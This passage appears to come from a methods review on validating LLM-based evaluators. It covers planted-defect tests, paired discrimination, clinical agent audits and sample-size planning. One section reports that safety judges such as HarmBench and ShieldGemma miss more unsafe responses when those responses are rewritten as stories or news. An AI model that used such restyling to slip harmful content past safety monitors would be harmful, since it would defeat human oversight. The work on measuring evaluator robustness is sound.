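Delcourt and colleagues compared six evaluators of class diagrams, made from three models and two prompts. They concluded that the evaluators that did best at detecting planted defects were mostly the ones that did best in a human assessment. But the two tests measured different abilities. In the human assessment, people checked how many of an evaluator's complaints about undamaged diagrams were valid, and nobody measured how many real problems it missed. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.3-Codex could therefore detect the same share of planted defects even though one made far more invalid complaints than the other.

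The human assessment was also an unreliable standard. Two people with relevant training independently judged each of the 428 complaints, and they gave the same label only 65% of the time (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32), so another person had to settle many of the cases. When people agree this little, a mismatch between the two rankings could be due to problems with either test.

Hassell and colleagues' evaluators also ranked in the same order on damage detection as on accuracy, but there were only three of them. In all of these studies, part of the link may reflect general ability, since a strong model will usually do better than a weak one on both a noise test and a comparison with people. A link that comes from general ability doesn't help a team choose between two prompts for the same model.

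### An experiment that could decide the matter

A larger version of Ludwick and Hsiao's comparison, with perhaps 40 evaluators, could answer the question. If the correlation between noise results and human agreement were 0.6, a study of 11 evaluators would give an interval from about 0 to 0.88, while a study of 40 would give one from about 0.35 to 0.77. The 40 should include several prompts for each model, so that the researchers can check whether noise tests still predict human agreement among evaluators that use the same model.

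The researchers would fix every evaluator's prompt and threshold before running either test, which Cho and colleagues did not do. They would then collect ordinary outputs from real systems, including enough bad ones, and have people label them. For the noise test, they would plant errors in a separate set of good outputs from the same systems and add harmless edits as a control. At least two models should write the errors, because switching the model that wrote them changed the result for news summaries from 0.04 to 0.83.

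They would also have to say which people the evaluators are supposed to agree with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one evaluator with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. Its scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowd workers. The crowd's combined ratings were reliable, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the gap. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the evaluator's scores did, so the two groups seem to have been judging different things. Narayanan also found that scaling the evaluator up 64-fold didn't close the gap. An evaluator has only one result on a given noise test, and that result can't predict both a correlation of about 0.5 with one group and about 0.05 with another. The experiment should therefore use a named group whose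 judgement matters for the task, or report each group separately.

To test whether the noise test can rank evaluators, the researchers would correlate the evaluators' paired discrimination on damaged outputs with their agreement with people on ordinary ones. To test whether it can certify a single evaluator, they would first decide what counts as good enough, such as a recall of at least 80% and a false alarm rate of at most 10% against human labels. They would then use half of the evaluators to choose a pass mark for the noise test and apply it to the other 20.

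Suppose ten of those 20 evaluators pass the noise test. If nine of the ten also meet the human standard, and only two of the ten that fail do, passing is strong evidence that an evaluator is good enough for that task. If five in each group meet the standard, passing doesn't help predict which evaluators will meet it. The test could still be useful if only five of the ten that pass meet the standard, as long as none of the others do. A team could then use damaged outputs to narrow down its candidates, but it would need human labels before trusting the top candidate.

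## Whether results carry over to real faults and new data

An evaluator that catches planted errors may still miss the errors that systems make on their own, especially if the two kinds look different, as they do in TOWER's noise test. Software testers have studied this problem for decades. Andrews and colleagues (2005) compared planted and real faults in several programs. Faults made with the simple rules of mutation testing, called mutants, were similar to real ones, but faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, examined 357 real faults in five open-source programs. Tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, and not only because they ran more of the code. The evidence on LLM evaluators is more mixed.

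### Planting errors in an agent's medical work

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Neda Ghafouri tested evaluators of AI agents that use electronic health records. The agents work in a simulated hospital system, where they look up lab results, record measurements, and order drugs, tests and referrals.

Ghafouri started with 193 correct records of an agent's actions, 137 from real runs and 56 from scripts. All 193 had passed the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker, which confirms, for example, that the agent looked up a required lab result before placing an order. Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies, each with one error of a known type, and 60 copies with harmless edits, such as reordered fields. Six open-weight models judged every record separately, without comparing faulty copies with their originals. The instructions and the amount of evidence varied,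 and the models gave 32,112 verdicts in total.

### Why recall alone misleads

Ghafouri's main measure is paired discrimination, the flag rate on the faulty copies minus the flag rate on their originals. Counting pairs gives the same figure:

paired discrimination = (pairs with only the faulty copy flagged − pairs with only the original flagged) / all pairs

Paired discrimination is 1 if an evaluator flags every faulty copy and no originals, and 0 if it flags faulty copies and originals equally often. Suppose that in 100 pairs an evaluator flags both records 50 times, only the faulty copy 30 times, only the original 5 times and neither 15 times. Its recall is 80%, but it also flags 55% of the originals, so its paired discrimination is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25.

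When the evaluators received only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records. For faults that left the final answer unchanged, their paired discrimination was −0.01. Their recall was still 89% on the 12 faults that Ghafouri's rules classed as able to cause permanent harm or death. All 12 belonged to fault types that never changed the final answer, so the evaluators received the same text for the faulty and correct versions and couldn't have been responding to the fault.

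Recall can also change when an evaluator's ability to detect faults doesn't. Mohammadi reran the reply-only evaluator with the same model and prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model. Its recall on faults that don't affect the reply fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, while its paired discrimination stayed at zero.

### Faults that never reach the evaluator

No evaluator can detect a fault that leaves its input unchanged, however capable the model or good the prompt. Detecting such a fault requires giving the evaluator more evidence, or tools to find that evidence.

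Ghafouri measured how much more evidence helped. In every row of this table, the evaluators had instructions to check each step:

| What the evaluators received | Paired discrimination, final answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, final answer changed | Correct records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
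| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The first row shows that a fault can reach the evaluator and still be undetectable. If an agent misreports a patient's potassium level, the final answer changes, but an evaluator that has only the answer can't tell that the number is wrong. When evaluators could also compare the answer with the record system's responses, paired discrimination rose by 0.39 overall and by 0.64 for misreported values.

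Adding the agent's reasoning didn't help overall and lowered paired discrimination on misreported values by 0.18. Perhaps a false value seemed better supported when the reasoning repeated it. Harmless edits had little effect, so the evaluators weren't just reacting to signs of editing.

Comparing the setups only on the most dangerous faults would have led to the wrong choice. When the evaluators saw tool calls but no responses, they caught all 12 of these faults every time. When they saw the full record, they missed them 6% of the time but raised far fewer false alarms.

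With the same evidence, changing the instructions made a difference of at most 0.10. Instructions mattered more in Mohammadi's customer-support test. An evaluator that received every step but had to judge only the reply had a paired discrimination of 0.69 on faults that didn't affect the reply. Telling it to check each step raised the score to 1.00.

### The errors that stayed hard to detect

Even with the full record, the evaluators detected some kinds of error much more often than others. The middle column below is their average recall:

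| Fault | LLM evaluators | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 99% | 30% |
| Wrong patient | 98% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 95% | 0% |
| Required lab check skipped | 95% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 93% | 100% |
| Action reported but never taken | 80% | 100% |
| Order conflicts with the lab result | 78% | 100% |
| Lab value misreported | 49% | 70% |

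Misreported values were the hardest errors for the evaluator, with a paired discrimination of only 0.45. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine that mentioned a conflict between the reported value and the record. In those cases the evaluator had found the error but still gave a "safe" verdict.

Skipped lab checks are harder to detect than their 95% recall in the table suggests. Paired discrimination for missing steps was at most 0.74, so the evaluators must also have flagged at least 21% of the correct versions. Their overall false alarm rate was only 6% because they raised fewer false alarms on other kinds of task.

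Medical training didn't improve paired discrimination, which was 0.73 for MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Gemma 3 27B, and 0.81 for the general model. MedGemma also missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five evaluators missed none. Combining all six evaluators raised paired discrimination only to about 0.85, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

A majority vote of the evaluators caught 87% of the faults and the rule-based checker caught 71%. Flagging every record that either one flagged caught 97%. The majority vote caught every wrong unit and wrong code, and the checker caught every fault of five other types, so the dozen or so faults that both missed must all have been misreported values.

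The 97% is a recall figure, so it needs the same caution as the others. The checker couldn't raise false alarms on the correct records, because Ghafouri had selected only records that passed it. Many of its rules also matched the planted faults closely. On ordinary runs it might flag acceptable work or miss errors that nobody wrote a rule for. False alarms would matter a great deal there, since only 25% of the best single evaluator's flags would be correct if 1% of records were faulty, and 63% if 5% were.

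### Omissions

A skipped lab check leaves a trace because the record contains an order with no result to support it, but a fact left out of a written summary may leave none. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on notes of medical consultations, which doctors increasingly have AI tools write. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with a correct version and a copy with one error. The copy left out a fact from the transcript in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered fact in the other 202.

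Fox and colleagues also use the term "paired discrimination", but for the share of pairs in which the damaged note scores lower, with ties counting as half. Guessing therefore gives 0.5. Doubling their figure and subtracting 1 puts it on a scale like Ghafouri's, where guessing gives 0. Here are the ranges for eight evaluator designs on both scales:

| Error | Fox and colleagues' scale | Scale where guessing gives 0 |
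|---|---|---|
| Fact added or altered | 0.79 to 0.94 | 0.58 to 0.89 |
| Fact left out | 0.50 to 0.63 | 0 to 0.27 |

Even the best design was of little use for detecting omissions in individual notes. It flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones.

This is probably because an evaluator can look up an invented symptom in the transcript but has nothing to look up when an allergy is missing from the note. Asking it to check for missing information, having it give a score instead of a yes or no, and running it eight times raised the result only from 0.50 to 0.63. It helped more to have the evaluator first list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. A version with separate calls for each stage caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A version that did everything in one call, with more room to reason,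 caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both versions still missed most omissions, and they nearly always failed when the omitted fact also appeared elsewhere in the note.

Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in AI-written notes. An evaluator could therefore do very well on a test that planted only false statements and still miss most of the errors in practice.

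Evaluators of radiology reports have a similar weakness. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), the evaluators detected most of the false findings that researchers had planted, but every evaluator undercounted missing findings when a report had more than one.

### How finely errors can be graded

In Ghafouri's study, paired discrimination was 0.16 higher for the most dangerous faults than for the rest, but the type of error may explain the difference. Nine of those 12 faults were wrong doses, which evaluators detected well in general. Ghafouri also assigned the levels of harm by rule, and no clinician reviewed them.

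Any such comparison depends on raters being able to tell the levels apart. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) graded answers to factual questions on a nine-level scale, from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for a major fabrication, in steps of 0.5. In a pilot study, human rating reliably distinguished only six levels. The human rater seldom used the half-point levels, and the LLM evaluators used them even less. The evaluators probably distinguished fewer than six levels, though Wang doesn't give a number for them.

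The evaluators showed the same weakness in larger samples. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, a single evaluator scored 0.37 and a single human rater 0.66. The evaluators also exaggerated errors more often than people did: when they gave a 2, meaning a moderate error, the answer deserved a 0 or 0.5 in 33.5% of cases, compared with 13.7% when people gave a 2.

In the pilot, the evaluators caught every answer that the human rated 3 or higher. But the published rates imply that there were only two such answers among 100, and that the evaluators rated seven others as equally severe. Two cases are too few to show that the evaluators reliably catch severe errors.

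The evaluators did better at comparing models. Wang ranked 15 models by how quickly their errors became rarer as severity increased, and the ranking based on evaluators' scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the one based on human scores. In a separate check, merging the nine levels into five produced a ranking that had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original. Wang concludes that users need the full scale. The low correlation may instead mean that the ranking is fragile, since it depends on distinctions that raters struggle to make.

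A written rubric can make severity ratings more consistent. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of medical facts without a rubric, kappa was 0.18. With a rubric, it was 0.66, although the pair of models and the set of facts also changed.

### From planted errors to real ones

Mohammadi compared planted and real errors of the same general type. One planted fault made the customer-support agent stop before finishing its task, and an evaluator that checked every step flagged 44 of 50 such cases. Mohammadi then had a model do the agent's job in 60 new cases. Rule-based checks found 13 failures, all early stops, but the evaluator flagged only six of them. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded like a solution, whereas the planted failures always ended with a holding message.

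There were only 13 real failures, and the same model acted as both agent and evaluator. Still, a gap between 88% and 46% would rarely arise by chance.

Even the wording of a planted error can affect whether an evaluator catches it. Another fault Mohammadi planted added one of four invented promises to the agent's reply. One evaluator caught the promise about a voucher all eight times, but caught the other three only once in 42 cases. Its overall recall of 18% doesn't describe its performance on any of the four well, and a different mix of promises would have changed that figure.

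The faults found in Ghafouri's real runs also differed from the planted ones. The rule-based checker found a problem in nine of the 587 runs that the benchmark's grader accepted. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but hadn't looked up the lab result that justified this. The planted version of a skipped check always included an order, so the evaluators' 95% recall may not apply to these cases. Ghafouri used only the grader and the checker to look for errors in the real runs, so it is unknown how many the LLM evaluators would have caught.

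Thresholds may not carry over either. Fox and colleagues' one-call method flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10. This worked on their benchmark because 90% to 94% of the complete notes scored 10. They then tried it on notes from commercial products. Only 55.8% of the notes in which a review panel had found no errors scored 10, so the same rule would flag about 44% of them. Some of those notes might contain omissions that the panel missed, but a team still couldn't use the rule unchanged. With a new threshold, the method still caught more omissions than the best of the eight simpler designs, at half the false alarm rate.

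The same researchers tested the best of the eight designs on errors that physicians had labelled in other medical texts. Paired discrimination was 0.83 on Fox and colleagues' scale, compared with 0.94 for the added and altered facts in the researchers' own notes. The other texts had no transcript to check them against, so the drop may have little to do with how realistic the errors were.

### Safety judges and writing style

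New data can cause problems even when the errors themselves stay the same. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 model responses, half of them unsafe, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, as news and as stories. A person who labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels agreed with at least 99% of them, so the rewriting had almost no effect on whether a response was safe. It had a large effect on some safety judges, which are evaluators built to detect harmful content:

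| Safety judge | Unsafe responses missed: original | News | Story | False alarms: original | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 24% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 52% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Each response counts for 2 percentage points, so WildGuard's increase is only five responses. HarmBench's increase of 24 points is much harder to attribute to chance. Bullet points had little effect on any judge's miss rate.

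Three of the judges became more lenient with stories, missing more unsafe responses but also raising fewer false alarms. For WildGuard, recall minus the false alarm rate fell only from 0.86 to 0.82, so most of the change was a shift towards labelling responses safe, whether or not they were. For HarmBench, it fell from 0.66 to 0.50, so that judge also got worse at distinguishing safe from unsafe responses.

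Correcting for known errors would fail here if the error rates came from the original responses. HarmBench would flag 39% of the stories, and the usual correction with those error rates would lower the estimate of unsafe stories to 26%, while the true figure is 50%.

### Changes of model, topic and language

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measures how the accuracy of four safety judges varies with the model that wrote the response. People labelled 6,642 responses from four models to harmful requests, and the judges classified the same responses. In the main comparison, half of the responses were harmful, so guessing would be 50% accurate. For requests in their plain form, the HarmBench judge was 45% accurate on responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate on those from Gemma 3 27B.

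Accuracy also differed between categories of harm, such as cybercrime and harassment, and between individual requests. When the researchers kept only the 41 of the 100 requests on which the judges had done best, average accuracy rose from below 60% to 70%. Some of this improvement comes from choosing the requests after seeing the results.

The paper concludes that safety judges are on average only slightly better than a coin flip in this kind of testing. This conclusion is too broad, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, and they considered just 1,437 of those 6,642 responses harmful. The sample therefore left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and contained many responses that a similar program had already misclassified. The judges would probably do much better on the full set of responses. But a team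 that uses a judge to look for rare harmful responses will mostly act on flagged responses, so this weakness still matters.

Agreement between the judges was no guarantee of accuracy. On some requests they agreed almost unanimously with each other and still disagreed with people.

An evaluator's agreement with people can also vary by language. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), the safety judge Qwen Guard agreed with human labels on all 50 Korean responses but on only 70% of the 50 Swahili responses. The labellers read the Swahili responses in Korean translation, so translation errors might account for part of the difference. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), where evaluators judged the work of AI agents, one evaluator disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and another in 23% to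 41%. The evaluators tended to be more lenient than people.

Some evaluators are less sensitive to their data. *SalamahBench* (2026) tested Arabic language models as safety judges, using four labels. One of these judges, Karnak, was consistent but not very accurate, scoring between 57.5% and 62.1% on responses from three models. Qwen3Guard, a model built for safety classification, correctly classified 84.7% of responses in the same human-labeled set.

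## How to design a validation study

A team usually has to run its own validation study because an evaluator's accuracy can change with the topic, the language and the system it judges. Suppose an online shop's chatbot answers customers' questions from the shop's help pages. It writes 10,000 answers a week, and a small pilot suggests that about 6% are unfaithful, meaning they contradict the help pages, add something the pages don't support, or leave out a condition that matters. The shop wants an evaluator to flag these answers so staff can check them before customers see them.

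### Deciding which errors are acceptable

The shop should first work out what different error rates would mean in practice. An evaluator with a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% would flag 480 of the 600 unfaithful answers and 940 of the 9,400 faithful ones. Staff would have 1,420 answers to check each week, and the 120 unfaithful answers the evaluator missed would reach customers. If staff can check only 1,500 answers a week, a false alarm rate of 16% would be too high, whatever the recall.

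The two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe an evaluator at Netflix that checks short explanations of why the service recommends a title. Members see any bad explanation the evaluator misses, whereas the system rewrites or drops any good one the evaluator rejects. They therefore gave three times as much weight to catching bad explanations as to passing good ones when they tuned the evaluator.

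A target for overall agreement would be a mistake here, because only about 6% of the answers are unfaithful. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports a case with nearly the same share of bad items. Language models checked BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that are each supposed to contain one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. Human judges considered 5.5% of the pairs faulty. When choosing the better sentence, the models agreed with the human majority 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single person found 47%.

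### Sampling real answers

The validation set should come from the answers the evaluator will judge. The shop could draw them at random from several recent weeks, so that one sale or one broken help page doesn't dominate the sample. Hand-picked examples are useful for writing the rubric, but they don't show how well the evaluator will do on ordinary answers. Kong and colleagues started with about 900 labelled explanations, including some that experts wrote to cover known problems and some that a model wrote to be borderline. About 54% were bad, far more than in normal use. They point out that results on this set measure agreement on a balanced and unusually difficult sample, not the rate of defects members would see.

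Researchers often choose items by the evaluator's own verdicts, to make sure that each verdict is well represented. This distorts recall and the false alarm rate unless they reweight the results. Suppose the shop labels 200 answers that the evaluator flagged and 200 that it passed:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the week | 1,420 | 8,580 |
| Answers labelled | 200 | 200 |
| Labelled unfaithful | 68 | 3 |
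| Answers that each labelled one represents | 7.1 | 42.9 |
| Estimated unfaithful answers in the week | 483 | 129 |

Weighting lowers estimated recall from 96% (68 out of 71) to 79% (483 out of 612). It also lowers the false alarm rate from 40% to 10%, because the unweighted sample contains far too many flagged answers.

Weights remove the bias, but the recall estimate is still imprecise because it depends heavily on the three unfaithful answers among those that the evaluator passed. If people had found two, the estimate would have been 85%, and if they had found four, 74%. In this example, the most efficient split for estimating recall is about one flagged answer to six passed ones. A random sample has almost exactly that ratio, so choosing answers by verdict gains very little. Choosing by verdict is more useful for estimating how many flags are correct, which needs no weights because all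 the flagged answers come from one group.

Cho and colleagues ran TOWER on 8,000 predictions, then chose 501 for the human test so that roughly a third had each of its three verdicts (trustworthy, untrustworthy and undefined). They reported 48% recall without reweighting, so recall on all 8,000 could be higher or lower, depending on how often TOWER gave each verdict. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* also spread its items evenly over the evaluator's score levels, but states that the agreement figures describe the validation sample and not the raw output.

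### How many answers to label

The number of bad items limits how precisely a study can measure recall. TOWER caught 10 of 21 untrustworthy predictions. Even if those 21 had been a simple random sample, the 95% interval for recall would run from about 0.28 to 0.68, which is too wide to show whether TOWER catches more than half of such predictions.

Medical researchers use Buderer's formula to plan studies of this kind. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives it in a form that becomes, for the shop:

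random answers needed = 1.96² × recall × (1 − recall) / (margin² × share of answers that are unfaithful)

To estimate a recall of 0.8 to within 10 percentage points, the shop needs 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01, or about 62 unfaithful answers. Unfaithful answers make up 6% of the total, so the shop has to label roughly 1,000 random answers to find that many. The same sample contains about 940 faithful answers, enough to estimate a false alarm rate of 10% to within 2 points.

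Generally recommended sample sizes can be far too small for this purpose. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system in a comparison, but that number is meant for correcting an average score. Thirty random answers from the shop would include only about two unfaithful ones.

Even 62 unfaithful answers may be too few if the shop wants to rule out a poor evaluator. Suppose it will use the evaluator only if the whole 95% interval for recall is above 70%. The evaluator would then have to catch at least 51 of the 62, and an evaluator with a true recall of 80% would do so only about 40% of the time. To raise that chance to 80%, the shop would need about 150 unfaithful answers, which means labelling about 2,500 randomly chosen answers. It should choose the sample size before seeing any results, because collecting more labels only after a failure gives a poor evaluator extra chances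 to pass.

### Enriched sampling

The shop can label fewer answers if it samples more heavily from those likely to be unfaithful, as long as it identifies them with a signal other than the evaluator being tested. Suppose a simple program measures how many of an answer's words appear in the help pages and marks 1,000 of the week's answers as suspicious. If 42% of these are unfaithful and only 2% of the other 9,000 are, the shop could label 210 suspicious answers and 420 of the others. These 630 labels would estimate the evaluator's recall about as precisely as labels on 1,000 randomly chosen answers.

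Each suspicious answer then represents 1,000/210, or about 4.8 answers, and each of the others represents about 21.4. If the evaluator catches 74 of 88 unfaithful answers in the suspicious group and 5 of 8 in the other group, its unweighted recall is 82%. The weighted recall is:

(74 × 4.8 + 5 × 21.4) / (88 × 4.8 + 8 × 21.4) = 78%

This works because the shop chose the sampling rates and so knows them exactly. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* makes the same point about its own two-stage design, in which a model rates every item and people rate a sample chosen with known probabilities. Every answer must have some chance of being selected, because if the shop labelled only suspicious answers, it could not use weighting to estimate how many unfaithful answers the evaluator missed among the rest.

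Enrichment is worth the trouble only when the groups it separates differ sharply. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, which aimed to estimate an average rating, sampling two types of item at different rates reduced the number of human ratings needed by up to 12.9%. The reduction was barely 2% when the evaluator was only moderately better on one type than on the other.

### Labelling without seeing the evaluator's verdict

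Three people should label each answer independently, without knowing the evaluator's verdict. Some studies instead show people the verdict and ask whether they agree. In *RobustMAD* (2026), five experts reviewed 370 verdicts this way, seeing both the evaluator's score and its explanation. The researchers chose this method to reduce fatigue, and tried to limit the evaluator's influence by using experts who hadn't helped write the questions. That prevents one kind of bias, but the experts still read a persuasive argument for the score before deciding.

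*DyMT-ESB* (2026) separates the two tasks. People first labelled conversations for social bias on their own. Where they had disagreed with the evaluator, they then read its reasoning and said whether its label was acceptable. They accepted many of the labels, but the paper warns against treating this as independent agreement. People reconsidered only their disagreements, so the second round could raise measured agreement but not lower it. The shop could use such a round to find unclear rules in its rubric, but it should calculate recall from the original labels.

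*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) shows how to blind a labeller thoroughly. The labeller judged 400 claims in random order without seeing the evaluator's verdict, its reasoning or the name of the model that wrote the claim. The labeller and the evaluator had the same information, which makes this a fair test of how well the evaluator uses what it receives. But the shop also wants to know about errors the evaluator can't detect from that information, so labellers should be able to read the full help pages even if the evaluator reads only a few extracts.

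A second labeller is needed to find out how clear the task is. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert labelled 320 responses and another labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the evaluator's. On the hardest question, which had four possible labels, kappa was 0.52 between the evaluator and the first expert and 0.54 between the two experts. The paper concludes that much of the difficulty came from the categories themselves. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the evaluator matched the experts on only 44.9% of the responses that they both labelled the same way. With three labellers, the shop could also run a replacement test such as AltRA-Test, which often needs only about 100 items.

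The labellers shouldn't have helped to build the evaluator. In TOWER, three authors labelled the validation set and had to try to ignore what they knew about how the evaluator worked. They took a good precaution by guessing each text's category before judging the explanation, so that they had to read the text. The shop could similarly ask labellers to find the relevant passage in the help pages before giving a verdict. Labellers should also mark the unsupported words in any answer they call unfaithful, so that the shop can check whether the evaluator flagged the answer for the same reason. Kong and colleagues measure this because a correct rejection with the wrong explanation leads the system to fix the wrong thing.

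Labellers also need a "cannot tell" option, so that they don't have to guess when the help pages are unclear or contradictory.

Whoever runs the study should decide beforehand when to exclude a labeller. *ProactBench* (2026) did this and reported a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.48 with all labellers and 0.50 after excluding one crowd worker. Reporting both figures let readers see that the exclusion made little difference.

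Finally, the shop must write and tune the evaluator's prompt on a separate set of answers. Arawjo warns that adjusting the prompt after reading even a few disagreements counts as tuning. The evaluator will then do better on those answers than on new ones.

### Adding damaged answers

A random sample will contain few examples of rare errors, so the shop should add a second part to the study in which it plants errors deliberately. It could start with 200 answers that all three labellers called faithful. It makes two harmless edits to each one, such as rewording it and turning it into a list. It then makes nine damaged copies of each answer, using three types of error at three levels of severity:

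| Type of error | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed detail | Refund takes 6 days, not 5 | Return period is 60 days, not 30 | Customers can return items at any time |
| Unsupported addition | Confirmation arrives by text message | Returns are free | Shop pays compensation for late deliveries |
| Omission | Leaves out a minor fee | Leaves out the need for a receipt | Leaves out that sale items are not refundable |

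Severity here means how much an error could harm a customer. More severe errors may not be easier to detect, since a wrong number is equally easy to check whether the difference is large or small. The shop should therefore report results for each type of error.

Some answers won't suit every edit, and the shop should record how many it leaves out. At least two models should write the damaged copies, since earlier studies got different results when they changed the model that wrote the copies. If every edit works on every answer, the evaluator will judge 2,400 versions, including the clean originals. Judging each version three times would still cost little compared with the human labelling.

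People need to label only some of these versions. The shop could choose 20 with each of the nine kinds of damage and 40 with harmless edits, then mix them with unedited answers. Labellers shouldn't know which answers were edited or how badly, and no labeller should see two versions of the same answer. Their verdicts show how often people notice each kind of damage, which gives the shop a standard for judging the evaluator.

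If people miss a planted error, the shop shouldn't discard it straight away, because careful readers can overlook real mistakes. It can show them the original and altered versions side by side and ask whether the change makes the answer unfaithful. The item stays if they say yes. If they say no, the edit was harmless, and the evaluator's failure to flag it shouldn't count as a miss.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

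Before anyone sees the results, the shop should write down how it will calculate them:

- The main results are weighted recall and the weighted false alarm rate on ordinary answers, with the limits that the evaluator must meet.
- The shop will also report the confusion matrix, the evaluator's kappa with the majority label, and kappa between the labellers.
- If the majority can't tell whether an answer is faithful, the shop will leave it out of the main results, report how many such answers there were, and repeat the calculation with them counted as unfaithful.
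- For each type and severity of damage, it will report paired discrimination, along with the change in the flag rate after harmless edits.
- It won't draw conclusions from very small groups. *ProactBench* had only about four items for each combination of model and trigger, which its researchers considered too few for estimating kappa.

The plan should also include what to do if the two parts of the study give conflicting results. For example, the evaluator might meet both limits on ordinary answers but catch almost no omissions in the damaged ones. The shop could still use it to find false statements but would need another way to check for missing conditions.

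Nine damaged copies of one answer aren't nine independent pieces of evidence, so the margin of error has to account for the correlation between them. For example, the evaluator may miss the errors in all nine if the answer is about a confusing policy. If the correlation between catching one copy of an answer and catching another is 0.3, the 1,800 damaged copies carry only as much information as about 530 independent ones, and a margin of error that ignores this will be a little over half as wide as it should be.

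Cluster resampling keeps each original answer together with its edited copies when estimating a confidence interval. A program draws 200 of the original answers at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. Each time it draws an answer, it includes all of that answer's edited copies. The program recalculates the results, repeats the process several thousand times, and uses the middle 95% of the values as the interval. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend this method whenever verdicts come in groups, such as several criteria for one item. Ordinary answers can form groups too, because ten answers based on the same help page may share that page's problems.

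Arawjo advises against resampling with fewer than 100 items because, in simulations, most of the confidence intervals it produced were too narrow. Even with 100 items, they were too narrow for paired yes-or-no results, such as the shop's comparison of flags on clean and damaged copies. For one type of damage at one severity, each original supplies only one pair, so the shop can use the Bonett–Price interval, which did better in the simulations. If the evaluator flags 60% of the damaged copies and 10% of the clean ones, the margin of error on the 50-point difference would be about 8 points with 200 pairs and about 16 with 50. The shop can use cluster resampling for results that combine several kinds of damage, since it has 200 originals for those.

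### Repeating some of the human labelling

Human labels can be badly wrong even when a study looks well designed. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, examined three human evaluations that two other teams had each repeated as exactly as they could. Every time, one repeat supported the original and the other contradicted it. The table gives the correlations between the original average scores and those from each repeat:

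| What people judged | Sources of text compared | One repeat | The other repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of fact-checking explanations | 3 | 1.00 | −0.54 |
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 7 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Coherence of basketball reports | 5 | 0.93 | −0.57 |

Correlations between so few averages are imprecise, but other details also suggest that something went wrong. Summaries written by people scored 4.70 out of 5 in the original meeting study and 4.60 in one repeat, but only 2.40 in the other. Huidrom and Belz suspect that a programming error separated the scores from their texts. They suggest that someone may have accidentally reversed the scores for the basketball reports. They also consider whether one team happened to recruit unusual raters.

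They then had 12 groups of language models do the same tasks. The models' scores were close to the original results and the repeat that supported them, and Huidrom and Belz conclude that language models can help decide which human results to trust. This is reasonable evidence of an error in the other repeats, but weaker than 12 separate confirmations, because the groups were combinations of only eight models. The shop also can't use this method to validate its evaluator. If it used language models to choose between two sets of human labels, it would favour the labels that such models agree with, and would then be testing its own language model against those labels.

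A better check is to have new people relabel about 100 of the answers. The shop should do this before comparing any labels with the evaluator's verdicts, so it can't choose the set of labels that makes the evaluator look better. The severely damaged answers provide another check. If labellers seem to approve of answers that promise refunds at any time, the shop should look for a fault in its data before blaming the labellers.

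Researchers should test their analysis program on made-up labels for which they know the correct result, and keep the program. The raw responses from the study of fact-checking explanations were available, but the original scoring script wasn't. The two teams that repeated the study calculated different scores from the same responses.

### What to report

Two recent papers offer rules for reporting a validation study. Rao and Callison-Burch have an 11-item checklist, while the Minimum Viable Validation Protocol from Norman and colleagues has five steps:

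| Topic | Rao and Callison-Burch | Norman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Make agreement figures interpretable | Test an evaluator before use |
| Agreement | Accuracy, kappa, and a confusion matrix or precision and recall | Kappa or Krippendorff's alpha as the main result |
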